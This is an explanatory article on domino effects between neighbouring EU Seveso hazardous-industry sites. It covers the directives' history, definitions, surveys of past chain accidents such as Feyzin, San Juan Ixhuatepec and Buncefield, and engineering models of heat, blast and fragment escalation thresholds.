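# Domino effects between neighbouring Seveso establishments

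## What is a Seveso establishment, and what counts as a domino effect?

A Seveso establishment is an industrial site in the European Union that holds dangerous substances in quantities above a legal limit. Examples include refineries, chemical works, fuel depots and fertiliser warehouses. The name comes from an Italian town contaminated by a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Many of these sites stand next to one another in ports and chemical parks, where a fire at one company's tank can heat a neighbour's tank until it fails too. Engineers call such a chain of accidents a domino effect. European law requires public authorities to identify groups of establishments where an accident could be more likely or more serious because the sites are close together.

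### The 1976 accident and the three directives

At about 12:37 on Saturday 10 July 1976, a bursting disc (a plate that gives way when pressure gets too high) ruptured on a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. A white cloud poured from a roof vent for about twenty minutes. According to the British safety regulator HSE's summary, *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, the plant had interrupted production and left the batch without stirring or cooling. The disc was set to open at 3.5 bar, a pressure chosen with the compressed air in the transfer system in mind. A lower setting would have vented the reactor earlier and at a less hazardous temperature. The plant had no device to catch the released material, which included the highly toxic dioxin TCDD.

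HSE reports no human deaths from the dioxin, but many people fell ill, thousands of animals died, and many thousands more were slaughtered to keep TCDD out of the food chain. The Environment & Society Portal's *Seveso chemical disaster* reports that the company took almost a week to admit the accident and that more than 600 people had to leave their homes. The law on domino effects is named after this accident, although in HSE's account one reactor vented and no second accident followed.

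The European response came six years later in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), usually known as Seveso I. It had no article on domino effects. However, where one manufacturer had several installations less than 500 metres apart, the legal quantities applied to the group as a whole, because the short distance might aggravate the hazard. This rule did not cover neighbouring installations with different owners.

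The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, brought domino effects between different operators into the law. Its Article 8, headed "Domino effect", required authorities to identify establishments whose location, proximity and inventories could make a major accident more likely or worse. The Council also replaced the old list of installation types with a test based on the quantity of dangerous substances on the site, reasoning that a list could let equally hazardous plants escape regulation. These duties became mandatory on 3 February 1999, according to CORDIS's *Directive aims to prevent chemical disasters*.

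The current law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, which has applied since June 2015. It introduced a definition of a "neighbouring establishment" as one close enough to another to increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. It also began requiring operators to give the authority any details they have of neighbouring sites, including sites too small for the directive to cover. Article 9 sets out what authorities and operators do once they have found a domino group. The directive does not cover some common links between neighbours, including pipelines outside their sites and the transport of dangerous substances by road, rail or ship.

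### The two tiers

An establishment, in the 2012 directive, is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. Each substance has two qualifying quantities. A site that reaches the smaller one is lower tier, and a site that reaches the larger one is upper tier. These are some of the quantities that the European Parliament and Council set:

| Substance | Lower tier from (tonnes) | Upper tier from (tonnes) |
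|---|---|---|
| Liquefied flammable gases, including LPG | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Dioxins (as TCDD equivalent) | none | 0.001 |

A site can also qualify on the combined quantities of several substances. The operator divides each quantity by its limit and adds the fractions, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the site qualifies if any of the three totals reaches 1. A depot with 100 tonnes of LPG and 12,500 tonnes of petrol is below the upper-tier limit for each, but it is upper tier because 100/200 plus 12,500/25,000 equals 1.

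These counting rules include a small domino test. Operators leave a stock out of the sum if it amounts to no more than 2 per cent of the qualifying quantity and its position means that it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. Neither the test nor the sum extends beyond the site boundary. A company with 80 tonnes of LPG therefore runs a Seveso establishment, but two neighbouring companies with 40 tonnes each do not, even if their tanks stand just as close together.

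Operators in both tiers must notify the authority and write a policy for preventing major accidents, meaning emissions, fires or explosions that get out of control and seriously endanger people or the environment. Only upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report setting out possible accident scenarios and the measures against them. The quantity of dangerous substances is a sensible guide to how much harm a site could do by itself, but it can understate the harm from a domino effect, because a fire in a modest lower-tier store could spread to a large upper-tier one beside it.

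According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), the 27 member states had 11,059 Seveso establishments in 2022, on average 43 per cent of them upper tier and 57 per cent lower tier. Germany had 34 per cent of the total, France 11, Italy 9 and Spain 8. The largest categories were power generation and supply (15 per cent) and fuel storage (11 per cent). The total is growing slowly. The Commission gives the rise since 2018 as 168, but its 2018 figure of 10,836 implies a rise of 223.

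### Primary event, escalation vector, secondary event

A domino effect has three parts. The *primary event* is the accident that starts it, such as a pool of burning petrol around a leaking tank. The *escalation vector* is the physical effect that spreads the accident. The *secondary event* is the accident that results, such as the rupture of the tank next door. A secondary event can cause a tertiary one.

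*Safety and Security of Domino Effects in the Process Industry* (Chen, Reniers and Yang, 2022) describes the physical effects by which each type of accident can spread. Pool fires and jet fires spread by heat radiation or direct flame contact. An exploding vapour cloud spreads by overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure in a blast wave. A vessel of liquefied gas that bursts while hot spreads the accident by overpressure and flying fragments. In every case, the effect must be strong enough to damage what it hits.

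That list omits toxic clouds. Chen and colleagues explain that researchers usually neglect them because a toxic cloud does not directly damage the equipment it drifts over. By that standard, the 1976 release was of the kind least able to set off a domino effect. But the exclusion is a convention, and Khan and Abbasi's definition, one of those Chen and colleagues collect, counts a toxic load among the possible carriers. A cloud could plausibly cause an accident at a neighbouring site by driving the operators out of its control room.

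Definitions of a domino effect differ in several ways, including whether the follow-up event must make the outcome worse. Lees, whose handbook on loss prevention is a standard work, requires only that an event in one unit cause a follow-up event in another. Reniers and Cozzani, whose definition Chen and colleagues adopt, also require the overall consequences to be more severe than those of the primary event. Suppose an explosion levels a plant and cracks a drum next door, which leaks a few litres of solvent. This is a domino effect under Lees's definition, but under Reniers and Cozzani's it depends on whether the leak makes the outcome worse in any sense worth recording. Two people compiling lists of past domino accidents could reasonably disagree about that. Counts of such accidents therefore depend partly on the definition used.

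The legal meaning differs more sharply. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, which Britain has kept as its version of the Seveso rules, defines "domino effects" as the increase in the risk or consequences of a major accident because of the position of establishments, their proximity or their inventories. No accident has to happen. Two adjacent gas depots that have run for forty years without a fire can legally have domino effects, although an engineer would say they have never had one. Any one of the three factors is enough under the British wording, while the 2012 directive joins them with "and".

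Inspectors have to act before an accident happens, so the law treats domino effects as a property of places, and establishments that share it are called a *domino group*. Engineers reconstructing or predicting an accident use the term for a sequence of events. In this narrower sense, a domino effect is an accident in one unit or site that triggers further accidents in others, with worse overall consequences.

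### Boundaries and common causes

Chen and colleagues call a domino effect internal when the escalation vector starts and ends inside the same plant, and external when it crosses the plant boundary. Laurent, in *Qualitative and quantitative assessment of domino effect risks in industry*, reads the Seveso II and III directives as requiring operators to examine both. The physics is the same in both cases, and a merger of two neighbouring companies would turn an external domino effect into an internal one. The boundary affects who holds the information and who pays for the protection. The operator of the exposed tank may not know what the neighbour stores or how well the neighbour maintains it, and cannot order a fire wall built on someone else's land.

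It is harder to distinguish a chain of accidents from a *common cause*, a single event that makes several units or sites fail directly. If an earthquake splits a tank at each of two sites, there are two accidents but no domino effect, because neither accident caused the other. A useful test is whether the accident at the second site would still have happened if the first had been prevented. If it would have, as in the earthquake example, there was no domino effect.

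Domino effects are not always defined so strictly in the literature. Accidents that natural hazards trigger at industrial sites are called *Natech events*, and Chen and colleagues note that these could be treated as a special kind of domino effect, with the earthquake or flood as the primary event and the leak as the secondary one. They use a narrower definition, in which a Natech event becomes a domino effect only when the damaged equipment causes accidents at other installations. This keeps the two mechanisms distinct, though a single disaster can involve both.

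Simultaneous damage does not by itself show a common cause in this sense either. An explosion at one site may wreck the neighbours on either side at the same moment. Chen and colleagues call this a parallel domino effect, as opposed to a serial one, which passes from site to site in a single line. The explosion is an accident at one of the sites, so preventing it would have spared the others.

### Measures of risk

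The 2012 directive defines risk as the likelihood of a specific effect "within a specified period or in specified circumstances". The first half of that phrase corresponds to a frequency and the second to a conditional probability, the two quantities engineers use to calculate risk.

A *frequency* is the expected number of events per unit of time. For 2019 to 2022, the Commission's database holds 62 published events that met the criteria for a major accident, an average of 15.5 a year. (The Commission's figure of 22 a year fits only if one also counts 24 near misses and one other event.) Dividing 15.5 by roughly 11,000 establishments gives about 0.0014 major accidents per establishment per year, or one in every 700 years of operation. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since reports can take up to two years to appear.

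A *conditional probability* is the chance of one event given that another has happened. In an invented example, a serious tank fire breaks out at one site once in 1,000 years, and one in 50 such fires ruptures a tank at a second site. The conditional probability of the rupture, given the fire, is 0.02, and the frequency of the whole sequence is 0.001 × 0.02 per year, or once in 50,000 years. The same method applies to longer sequences. For flying fragments, Chen and colleagues describe a model that multiplies the likelihood of the explosion by the probabilities that it throws a fragment, that the fragment hits the target, and that the hit causes damage.

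*Individual risk* is the frequency with which a person at a given spot would be killed, usually assuming the person is always there. If a rupture with a frequency of 0.00002 per year would kill someone at a particular house with a probability of 0.1, it adds 0.00002 × 0.1, or two in a million per year, to the individual risk there. The figure is the same whether one person lives in the house or a hundred.

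*Societal risk* is the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people, and engineers usually draw it as a curve. If 200 people live at that distance and the rupture would kill about 20 of them, it adds a frequency of one in 50,000 years to the curve at 20 deaths. If the surrounding land were empty, it would add nothing. Domino effects matter particularly for societal risk because a second accident can turn an event with few deaths into one with many.

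Two sources of risk are *dependent* when an accident at one changes the probability of an accident at the other. If they are independent, the probability that both have an accident in the same year is the product of their separate probabilities. If accidents tend to happen together, that product is too low. Dependence may come from a domino effect or from a common cause, such as a flood or a maintenance contractor who makes the same mistake at both sites. It is mutual even when physical damage can spread in only one direction. Suppose an explosion at a large gas depot could destroy a small paint store next door, but a fire at the paint store could never reach the depot. Learning that the paint store has burned down still makes it more probable that the depot has exploded.

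## How have accidents spread in the past, and how often across a site boundary?

*Domino effects in chemical factories and clusters* (Swuste, Van Nunen and colleagues, 2021) dates the first documented domino accident to 1947, when a ship carrying ammonium nitrate caught fire and detonated in the port of Texas City. Other ships and an oil store on land then exploded, and almost 600 people died. The date is debatable, since one of the surveys the paper reviews goes back to 1917. Research into domino effects came only after accidents at Feyzin in France in 1966, Flixborough in England in 1974 and San Juan Ixhuatepec in Mexico in 1984.

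### Feyzin and San Juan Ixhuatepec

The Feyzin and San Juan Ixhuatepec accidents both began with a leak of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and led to a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE). A BLEVE happens when a vessel of pressurised liquefied gas suddenly fails. The liquid inside is well above its normal boiling point, so part of it turns to vapour at once. The explosion is mechanical and produces a blast wave and flying pieces of the vessel. If the gas is flammable, a fireball usually follows.

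At the Feyzin refinery, south of Lyon, a passing car ignited a cloud of leaking LPG. The fire spread to the spherical storage tanks, and an hour and a half later one of them burst in a BLEVE. Heat was the escalation vector up to this point. Fragments then caused several more BLEVEs. The fire also weakened the legs of other spheres, which tilted over without exploding, and some petrol and crude oil tanks caught fire. The water sprays came on but did not work adequately.

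The leak at San Juan Ixhuatepec, in the north of Mexico City, was at an LPG store run by the state oil company Pemex. *Fire as a primary event of accident domino sequences*, by Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi and Casal, gives the sequence as a vapour cloud explosion, jet fires (flames from gas escaping under pressure), BLEVEs and then more fire. The vapour cloud explosion probably broke the equipment that fed the jets. Heat from the flames caused the first BLEVEs only 70 seconds after the first jet fires. The later explosions threw LPG cylinders through the air, and some landed in the residential area next door. Swuste and colleagues describe a slightly different order, in which a BLEVE tore open the LPG pipelines and the resulting flames caused the later explosions. They put the number of deaths at about 650, the most in any recorded domino accident.

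Operators and firefighters had about 90 minutes before the first sphere exploded at Feyzin, but hardly more than a minute at San Juan Ixhuatepec in Mexico. Swuste and colleagues class both accidents as internal domino effects, although the harm at San Juan Ixhuatepec clearly extended beyond the site.

### What the surveys counted

To find out how accidents usually spread, researchers have compiled lists of domino accidents from published accounts and accident databases. One of the main databases is the Major Hazard Incident Data Service (MHIDAS), which HSE developed in 1986. *Business Intelligence for the Analysis of Industrial Accidents Based on Mhidas Database* (2021) gives its size as more than 9,000 reports. Researchers also use the European Union's eMARS, the Dutch FACTS and the French ARIA.

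Four surveys contain most of the statistics. Darbra and colleagues (2010) collected 225 domino accidents in process plants, storage and the transport of hazardous materials. Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues (2011) collected 224, dating back to 1917. *Investigation and analysis of historical Domino effects statistic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2012; not the Chen who co-authored the 2022 book on domino effects) covers 318. *The significance of domino effect in chemical accidents* (Hemmatian and three co-authors, 2014) covers 330, all from 1961 or later. Hemmatian and colleagues used a similar cut-off in a separate study of BLEVEs because, they wrote, industrial plants and transport were essentially different before 1960.

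| | Darbra and colleagues (2010) | Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues (2011) | Chen and colleagues (2012) | Hemmatian and co-authors (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 225 | 224 | 318 | 330 |
| Period | 1961–2007 | 1917–2009 | 1951–2012 | from 1961 |
| Fire first | 52% | 43% | – | 47% |
| Explosion first | 48% | 57% | – | 53% |
| Place of origin | Storage 35%, process plant 28%, transport 19%, loading and unloading 13% | Fixed installations 80%, transport 20% | Storage 42%, process plant 34%, transport with loading and unloading 25% | Process plant 38.5%, storage 33%, loading and unloading 10.6% |
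| Main causes | External events 31%, mechanical failure 29%, human error 21% | – | Human failure the likeliest cause in China | Mechanical failure 35%, external events 29%, human error 25% |
| Substances | Flammable in 89% | – | Flammable in 75% | LPG most frequent, then liquid hydrocarbons |
| Commonest sequence | Explosion then fire, and fire then explosion | – | Explosion then fire (25%) | Explosion then fire (43%) |

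An accident can have more than one cause, so the percentages need not add up to 100. "External events" is a broad category that includes natural hazards.

The four surveys are not independent evidence. Abdolhamidzadeh and Darbra, who led two of the earlier ones, both co-authored the 2014 survey. The surveys' periods and databases overlap, so they probably have many accidents in common. Their agreement on some points, such as the large share of flammable substances, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Swuste and colleagues, whose review runs to 2018, consider that the 2014 survey repeated the conclusions of the earlier ones. More recent work includes *Risk analysis of jet fires thermal effects* (2023), a Catalan doctoral thesis, but its historical analysis deals with jet fires, which according to the thesis started many domino accidents.

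The survey of 330 accidents is the most useful for following a chain past its first step, because Hemmatian and colleagues later published its event tree, a diagram splitting the accidents by what happened next. Of the 155 accidents that began with a fire, 103 were followed by an explosion and 52 by another fire. Of the 175 that began with an explosion, 142 were followed by a fire, 24 by another explosion and 9 by a toxic release.

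Only 48 of the 330 accidents (about 15 per cent) reached a third step, and the chance depended on how the accident had developed. A third step followed in 30 of the 142 cases where an explosion had caused a fire (21 per cent), 13 of the 103 where a fire had caused an explosion (13 per cent) and 5 of the 52 where one fire had caused another (10 per cent). None of the 24 double explosions or 9 toxic releases went any further, although these are small numbers.

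The 43 per cent in the table includes chains that continued after the fire. Chains that stopped at the fire make up 34 per cent, which is closer to the 25 per cent that Chen and colleagues report for their 318 accidents. The most common three-step chain in their study was explosion, fire, explosion, at 7.9 per cent.

### Why the fire and explosion shares disagree

Fire came first in 52 per cent of the accidents in the 2010 survey and in 43 per cent of those in the 2011 survey. If each survey were a random sample, its percentage would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the nine-point gap, equivalent to about 20 accidents, could be mostly chance. The surveys are not random samples, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how reliable the gap is.

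Some of the gap may come from how researchers classify the first event. Both Feyzin and San Juan Ixhuatepec started with a cloud of LPG that ignited. Hemmatian and colleagues classify Feyzin as a fire and San Juan Ixhuatepec as a vapour cloud explosion. Swuste and colleagues describe San Juan Ixhuatepec as a leak followed by a fireball and a BLEVE, and don't mention a cloud explosion. Researchers working from short database entries have to make the same choice with much less information.

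The mix of accidents in a survey also affects the share that start with fire. Hemmatian and colleagues separately examined 167 accidents that involved a BLEVE and classed 127 as domino accidents. Fire came first in 88 of the 127, or 69 per cent. LPG was involved in 71 per cent of them, and nearly half happened in transport. A survey with many LPG tankers will therefore tend to find more accidents that start with fire. This fits the 2010 survey, which has the highest share of fires and a large share of transport accidents. It does not explain the 2011 survey, where a fifth of the accidents happened in transport but most began with an explosion.

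The BLEVE study also uses the term "domino" broadly. In one typical case, a road tanker leaks after a crash, the leak ignites, and the flames heat the tanker until it explodes. Hemmatian and colleagues count this as a domino sequence of fire then explosion. It would not meet Lees's definition, which requires two units, because only one vessel is involved.

It may seem odd that explosions start about half of all domino accidents when fires are more common. Vílchez and colleagues, in a survey of 5,325 accidents that Hemmatian and colleagues cite, found 3.6 fires for every 3 explosions. Hemmatian and colleagues explain the difference by reach, since blast and fragments usually do damage much further away than flames or heat radiation. The two sets of figures can be combined to estimate how much more likely an explosion is to spread:

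(explosions ÷ fires among first events in domino accidents) × (fires ÷ explosions among all accidents) = (175 ÷ 155) × (3.6 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.35

On these figures, an explosion is about a third more likely than a fire to start a domino effect. This estimate is sensitive to the ratio of fires to explosions in accidents generally. In a survey of 1,932 road and rail accidents, one in 3.5 led to a fire and one in 9.5 to an explosion, which would make an explosion about three times as likely to spread. But the survey covers only transport, and most domino accidents happen at fixed sites, so the lower estimate is probably the better guide for a chemical park. Neither calculation gives the probability that a fire or an explosion will spread.

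### Across the site boundary

None of the four surveys counts the accidents that spread from one operator to another. The 2014 survey covers location, type of accident, materials, origin, causes, consequences and sequences, but not who owned the second unit. The others cover much the same ground. Swuste and colleagues observe that accident databases, unlike reports on individual accidents, usually contain little information about context, so it may not be possible to work out ownership from the records.

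About a fifth of the domino accidents in the 2010 and 2011 surveys happened in transport, so at most about 80 per cent could have spread from one fixed site to another. The true share must be much lower. Feyzin, Flixborough and San Juan Ixhuatepec, for example, all happened at fixed sites, but Swuste and colleagues class them as internal.

Another problem is that the category of external events may include accidents that spread from a neighbouring site. If a fire at one company damages a tank at another and someone reports only the second company's accident, the report would naturally list the cause as external and look much like one on a tank struck by lightning.

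Evidence on accidents that did affect neighbours has to come from individual cases. *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (Larsen, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) lists six accidents in industrial parks and near neighbouring sites, described by inspectors and others from 19 countries at a 2009 workshop in Norway.

The best-known case is the accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. In December 2005 a petrol tank there overflowed, and the resulting vapour cloud ignited and exploded. The explosion started fires that engulfed more than twenty tanks. The accident spread through overpressure from the explosion, then through heat and flames from the fires. The depot stood beside an industrial park with over 600 businesses, and the accident left the premises of 80 of them destroyed or unusable.

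The damage at Buncefield was enormous, but damage to a neighbouring site, such as blown-in office walls, counts as a domino effect only if it causes another accident. If some of those 80 businesses had been Seveso establishments, the same blast could have damaged tanks and pipes containing dangerous substances. How far the accident spread therefore depended a great deal on what was next door.

In 2001, a large quantity of ammonium nitrate residue detonated at a fertiliser plant in an industrial park in Toulouse, killing 30 people and sending thousands to hospital, but Larsen and colleagues report no notable domino effects. In another case, an oxygen tank exploded at a Seveso company after a change in the tank's material left it less able to withstand swings in pressure. The explosion did considerable damage to surrounding sites, but Larsen and colleagues mention no further accident there.

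The clearest case of a fire involving several companies' equipment happened at Priolo in Sicily in 2006. A pool of liquid burned in a pipe rack, a structure that carries many pipelines side by side, and the fire involved lines belonging to different operators. It presumably spread by flame contact or heat radiation across the short gap between the pipes. Several people were injured, and the firefighting eventually used up the water line's capacity. In a shared pipe rack, two companies' pipes can be much closer together than their tanks.

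The most recent of the six cases that affected another company happened in Belgium in 2008. A power failure at a refinery caused the collapse of its flare, which burns off unwanted gas. Droplets of hydrocarbon escaped and left an oily film over the surrounding area. A worker at a neighbouring site went to hospital with breathing problems. Two days later, a worker at a third site was replacing an oxygen bottle when a small jet fire seriously burned his arm. A hydrocarbon deposit on the bottle, probably from the refinery, had reacted with the little oxygen left inside.

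This chain passed from one company to another over two days, without heat, blast or fragments carrying it across the boundary. Its consequences were small compared with those of a major accident, so some definitions would not count it as a domino effect. Still, it casts some doubt on the convention that only vectors strong enough to damage equipment matter between neighbours.

Of the six cases, only the Priolo and Belgian ones clearly involve an accident spreading to another company's equipment or site. Workshop participants chose which cases to describe, so two out of six cannot be treated as a rate. The cases show that accidents can cross between operators in Europe, but they give little evidence that this happens often. The records are poor enough that it could happen more often than is known.

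### What the records leave out

Turning a count of domino accidents into a probability requires the number of occasions on which a domino effect could have happened. The surveys list the accidents that spread, but not the fires that burned out beside an undamaged tank or the years in which thousands of neighbouring tanks had no fire.

In the 2014 survey, countries outside the European Union and the other developed countries account for 24 per cent of all the accidents but 42 per cent of those in the twenty-first century. Swuste and colleagues describe this as an increase in frequency in the rest of the world and a slight decrease in the West. But the chemical industry may have grown faster in the rest of the world, and without the number of plants, these figures can't show whether the average plant there became more dangerous.

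The event tree can be misread in a similar way. It can show that 15 per cent of recorded domino accidents went on to a third step, because the survey includes those that stopped at the second. But it cannot show what proportion of fires and explosions reach a second step, because the survey includes only those that did. In the BLEVE study, an extreme case, all 88 initial fires in the event tree led to a BLEVE, which gives a probability of 1. Fires do not always cause BLEVEs, but the study included only accidents that involved one.

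Surveys that start from all accidents of a given type are more helpful because they come much closer to the conditional probability that an engineer wants. Gómez-Mares and colleagues (2008) collected 84 accidents involving jet fires, and in about half of them the jet fire started a domino sequence. That share is probably too high, because a small jet fire that an operator quickly shuts off is less likely to reach a database than one that destroys a storage area.

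Many incidents never get near that point. *Fifteen years of incident analysis*, by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, covers 326 incidents with hazardous substances at chemical companies between 2004 and 2018. A substance escaped in 90 per cent of them, but a fire or explosion occurred in only 28 per cent. In the domino surveys that give the first event, it is always a fire or an explosion. The RIVM report includes only incidents that posed a threat to workers.

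Near misses are harder still to find. One workshop case was a 2008 palm oil fire in Aarhus, Denmark, next to an upper-tier establishment that stored formalin and methanol. The fire did not become a major accident at the establishment, so it would fall outside a survey of domino accidents. But estimating how often a fire beside a Seveso site does not spread to it would require counting such events.

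The databases have other biases, some of which work in opposite directions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which runs eMARS, has collected reports of major accidents from member states since 1984. Reports from countries outside the European system are voluntary. Serious accidents and countries with good reporting are therefore likely to be over-represented. But very destructive accidents can be harder to reconstruct, so long chains of accidents may well leave the least evidence of how they began. In a bulletin on warehouses, the Joint Research Centre explains that investigations there are often incomplete because of the level of destruction, and that it studied only accidents with enough information to learn from.

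Better record-keeping can also look like a rise in accidents. Darbra and Casal (2004) used MHIDAS to study seaport accidents since the start of the twentieth century, and found that 83 per cent had happened in the last 20 years of the period. Ports did grow busier, but nobody was compiling the database for most of the century. Removing repeated entries left them with 471 accidents. Duplicates are a particular risk for domino accidents, because one chain can involve several substances and pieces of equipment, and a database might hold an entry for each.

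Even a complete accident record would give only averages. The figure of one half for jet fires, for example, combines flames that touched a vessel with flames that burned far from one, and well-insulated vessels with bare ones. To assess two particular tanks on either side of a site boundary, an engineer needs to know how much heat or blast would reach the second tank and whether that tank could withstand it.

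## How strong must a fire, blast or fragment be to damage a neighbouring plant?

Engineers measure the heat radiation reaching a tank in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²); strong sunlight delivers about 1 kW/m². They measure a blast by its peak overpressure in kilopascals (kPa); normal atmospheric pressure is about 100 kPa.

*Cascading Events Triggering Industrial Accidents* (Necci, 2015), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, reviews the escalation models for fire, blast and fragments. Valerio Cozzani, who supervised the thesis, co-authored most of the other work in this section, so the models have had less independent checking than the number of publications suggests.

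### How the effects weaken with distance

HSE describes two ways to calculate the heat reaching a distant object. The simpler one treats the fire as a single point. The radiation spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so a tank twice as far away receives about a quarter of the heat. This method is less accurate close to the fire, which is where a threatened tank usually stands. It requires the fraction of the fire's energy emitted as radiation, and most estimates of that fraction come from small-scale experiments. The second method treats the flame as a solid body that radiates from its whole surface. It requires the shape of the flame, its temperature or the power it emits per square metre, and how well radiation passes through the air.

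The strength of a blast depends on distance and energy, which engineers combine by dividing the distance by the cube root of the energy. An explosion with eight times the energy therefore produces the same overpressure twice as far away. Well away from the source, peak overpressure falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance, more slowly than heat does.

A fragment can hit only one target, whereas heat and blast fill a space and can damage everything in it at once. *Quantitative assessment of domino effect and escalation scenarios caused by fragment projection* (Tugnoli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2022) describes heat and blast as "field-like" for this reason. The chance of a hit falls with distance, but a fragment that hits may still be moving fast enough to break a vessel. In past accidents fragments have flown about 1 km, and in a recent one at Tarragona in Spain up to 3 km.

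Tugnoli and colleagues give the example of a vessel of nitrogen at 10 bar on an oil and gas installation. If it burst, the overpressure beyond 13 metres would be too low to threaten even weak tanks, but fragments could travel up to 424 metres. Spacing equipment further apart therefore protects well against this vessel's blast but poorly against its fragments.

### Fire and time to failure

Fire weakens a vessel's wall while the pressure on it rises, because typical steel loses strength rapidly above about 700 kelvin (430 °C) and the contents expand or vaporise as they heat up. Uneven heating adds further stress, and heat can melt seals. Atmospheric tanks, which store liquids at about the pressure of the surrounding air, have thin walls and usually fail under less intense heat than pressurised vessels.

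A fire takes time to make a vessel fail, and engineers call the interval between the start of the fire and the failure the vessel's *time to failure*. Blast and fragments cause damage almost at once, as Cozzani, Landucci and colleagues note in *Quantitative Assessment of Safety Barrier Performance in the Prevention of Cascading Events*.

This delay is why engineers usually leave out flash fires, in which a vapour cloud burns without producing much overpressure. A flash fire lasts seconds, whereas in one set of simulations an uninsulated pressurised vessel of 50 cubic metres lasted 202 seconds even when flames completely surrounded it. The most important exception is a tank with a floating roof, where a brief flame can ignite vapour around the seal at the roof's edge. Engineers also leave out toxic clouds, which do not damage equipment directly, and Necci notes that accidents seldom spread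 indirectly.

The simulations come from Landucci, Gubinelli and colleagues, in *Simplified Methods for the Assessment of Fired BLEVE Hazards*. Published fire tests covered too few vessel sizes and types of fire, so they built a detailed computer model of the temperature and stress at each point of the shell to calculate time to failure. Checked against the tests, the model always predicted failure too early, by less than 10 per cent. A faster model, which divides the vessel into a few zones with average values for each, differed from the detailed one by 15 per cent on average. They ran the faster model for many vessels and fires and fitted simple formulas to the results.

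The formulas require only the radiation intensity *I* in kW/m² and the vessel's volume *V* in cubic metres. With the coefficients that Cozzani and colleagues give, and time in seconds, they are:

- atmospheric tanks: ln(time to failure) = 9.877 − 1.13 ln(*I*) − 0.00002667 *V*
- pressurised vessels: ln(time to failure) = 8.845 *V*^0.032 − 0.95 ln(*I*)

For an atmospheric tank of 1,000 cubic metres, the first formula gives a time to failure of about 15 minutes at 15 kW/m², 23 minutes at 10 kW/m² and 51 minutes at 5 kW/m². A pressurised vessel of 100 cubic metres lasts about 36 minutes at 15 kW/m². These estimates are cautious because Landucci and colleagues designed the formulas to give the shortest credible time for a vessel with no insulation or water sprays. For the 50-cubic-metre vessel at 60 kW/m², the second formula gives under 8 minutes, while the simulation gave more than 15.

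A fire should not break a vessel if it burns out before the vessel's time to failure. If the fire lasts longer, the outcome depends on whether anyone cools the vessel or puts the fire out in time. In 2009, Landucci and others calculated the probability of failure as the chance that the emergency response takes longer than the vessel can last. They treated the response time as uncertain, with a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve).

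Suppose that the crews at an imaginary site take a median of 15 minutes to start effective cooling, and that one crew in ten takes more than 30. The 1,000-cubic-metre tank would then fail in about half of the fires that expose it to 15 kW/m², a fifth of those at 10 kW/m² and one in a hundred at 5 kW/m². If the crews took twice as long, the probability at 10 kW/m² would rise from about 21 to 68 per cent. Whether a neighbouring company's tank fails could therefore depend on whose fire crew responds and how soon someone tells the neighbour about the fire.

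### Escalation thresholds

Calculating a time to failure for every tank and every possible fire can be too much work, so engineers often begin with an escalation threshold, a level of heat or blast below which they treat a secondary event as not credible. Cozzani, Gubinelli and Salzano (2006), in *Escalation Thresholds in the Assessment of Domino Accidental Events*, revised the published values for heat, blast and fragments after finding wide uncertainty about which criteria to use. Cozzani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Approach*, revised them again using newer accident data and models of equipment damage, and they describe thresholds as deliberately conservative.

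For fire, the threshold depends on how long the vessel has to last. Landucci and colleagues give these values, along with distances beyond which a fire should not spread:

| | Atmospheric tank | Pressurised vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Heat threshold if help takes 10 minutes | 15 kW/m² | 60 kW/m² |
| Heat threshold if help takes 30 minutes | 10 kW/m² | 40 kW/m² |
| Safety distance from a jet fire | 50 m from the flame | 25 m from the flame |
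| Safety distance from a pool fire | 50 m from the pool's edge | 15 m from the pool's edge |
| Safety distance from a fireball | 25 m from the fireball's edge | Escalation not credible |

These thresholds depend on the emergency response as well as on the steel. A site with its own fire crew can justify a higher threshold than an identical site that waits for the public fire brigade. They are also set for a single fire, although a tank between two burning neighbours receives heat from both.

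The 10-minute thresholds agree fairly well with the time-to-failure formulas. At 15 kW/m², an atmospheric tank of 10,000 cubic metres lasts just under 12 minutes, and at 60 kW/m², a pressurised vessel of 100 cubic metres lasts a little under 10 minutes. The 30-minute thresholds are less cautious than the formulas, at least for vessels of this size. At 40 kW/m², the formula gives the same pressurised vessel only 14 minutes, and the heat would have to fall to about 18 kW/m² for it to last 30. Where help is half an hour away, an engineer would do better to calculate the time to failure than to rely on the threshold.

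Thresholds for blast vary far more. Necci reports published values from 7 to 70 kPa, depending on whether the damage is a ruptured vessel, a vessel pushed off its base or a broken pipe connection. Since overpressure falls slowly at long range, an explosion could exceed the lowest threshold several times further away than the highest. *Thresholds for domino effects and safety distances in the process industry* (Alileche, Cozzani and colleagues, 2015) describes several approaches in technical standards and scientific papers, and calls the assessment of domino effects still controversial. These differences also matter for regulation, because some authorities use thresholds to screen sites for domino groups.

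Tugnoli and colleagues use a blast overpressure threshold of 16 kPa for atmospheric equipment, taken from earlier work by Cozzani and others. Applying it to a nitrogen vessel gave them a limit of 13 metres. Fragments have no comparable threshold because most analysts assume that any hit causes damage.

The simplest way to use a threshold in a risk calculation is to set the probability of damage to 1 above it and 0 below it. With a threshold of 16 kPa, for example, a tank exposed to 15.9 kPa would be safe and one exposed to 16.1 kPa would certainly fail. Bagster and Pitblado (1991) instead used a probability that falls smoothly from 1 at the centre of the explosion to 0 at the threshold distance. Necci calls the certainty of damage at the centre potentially very unrealistic, because it applies however weak the explosion is.

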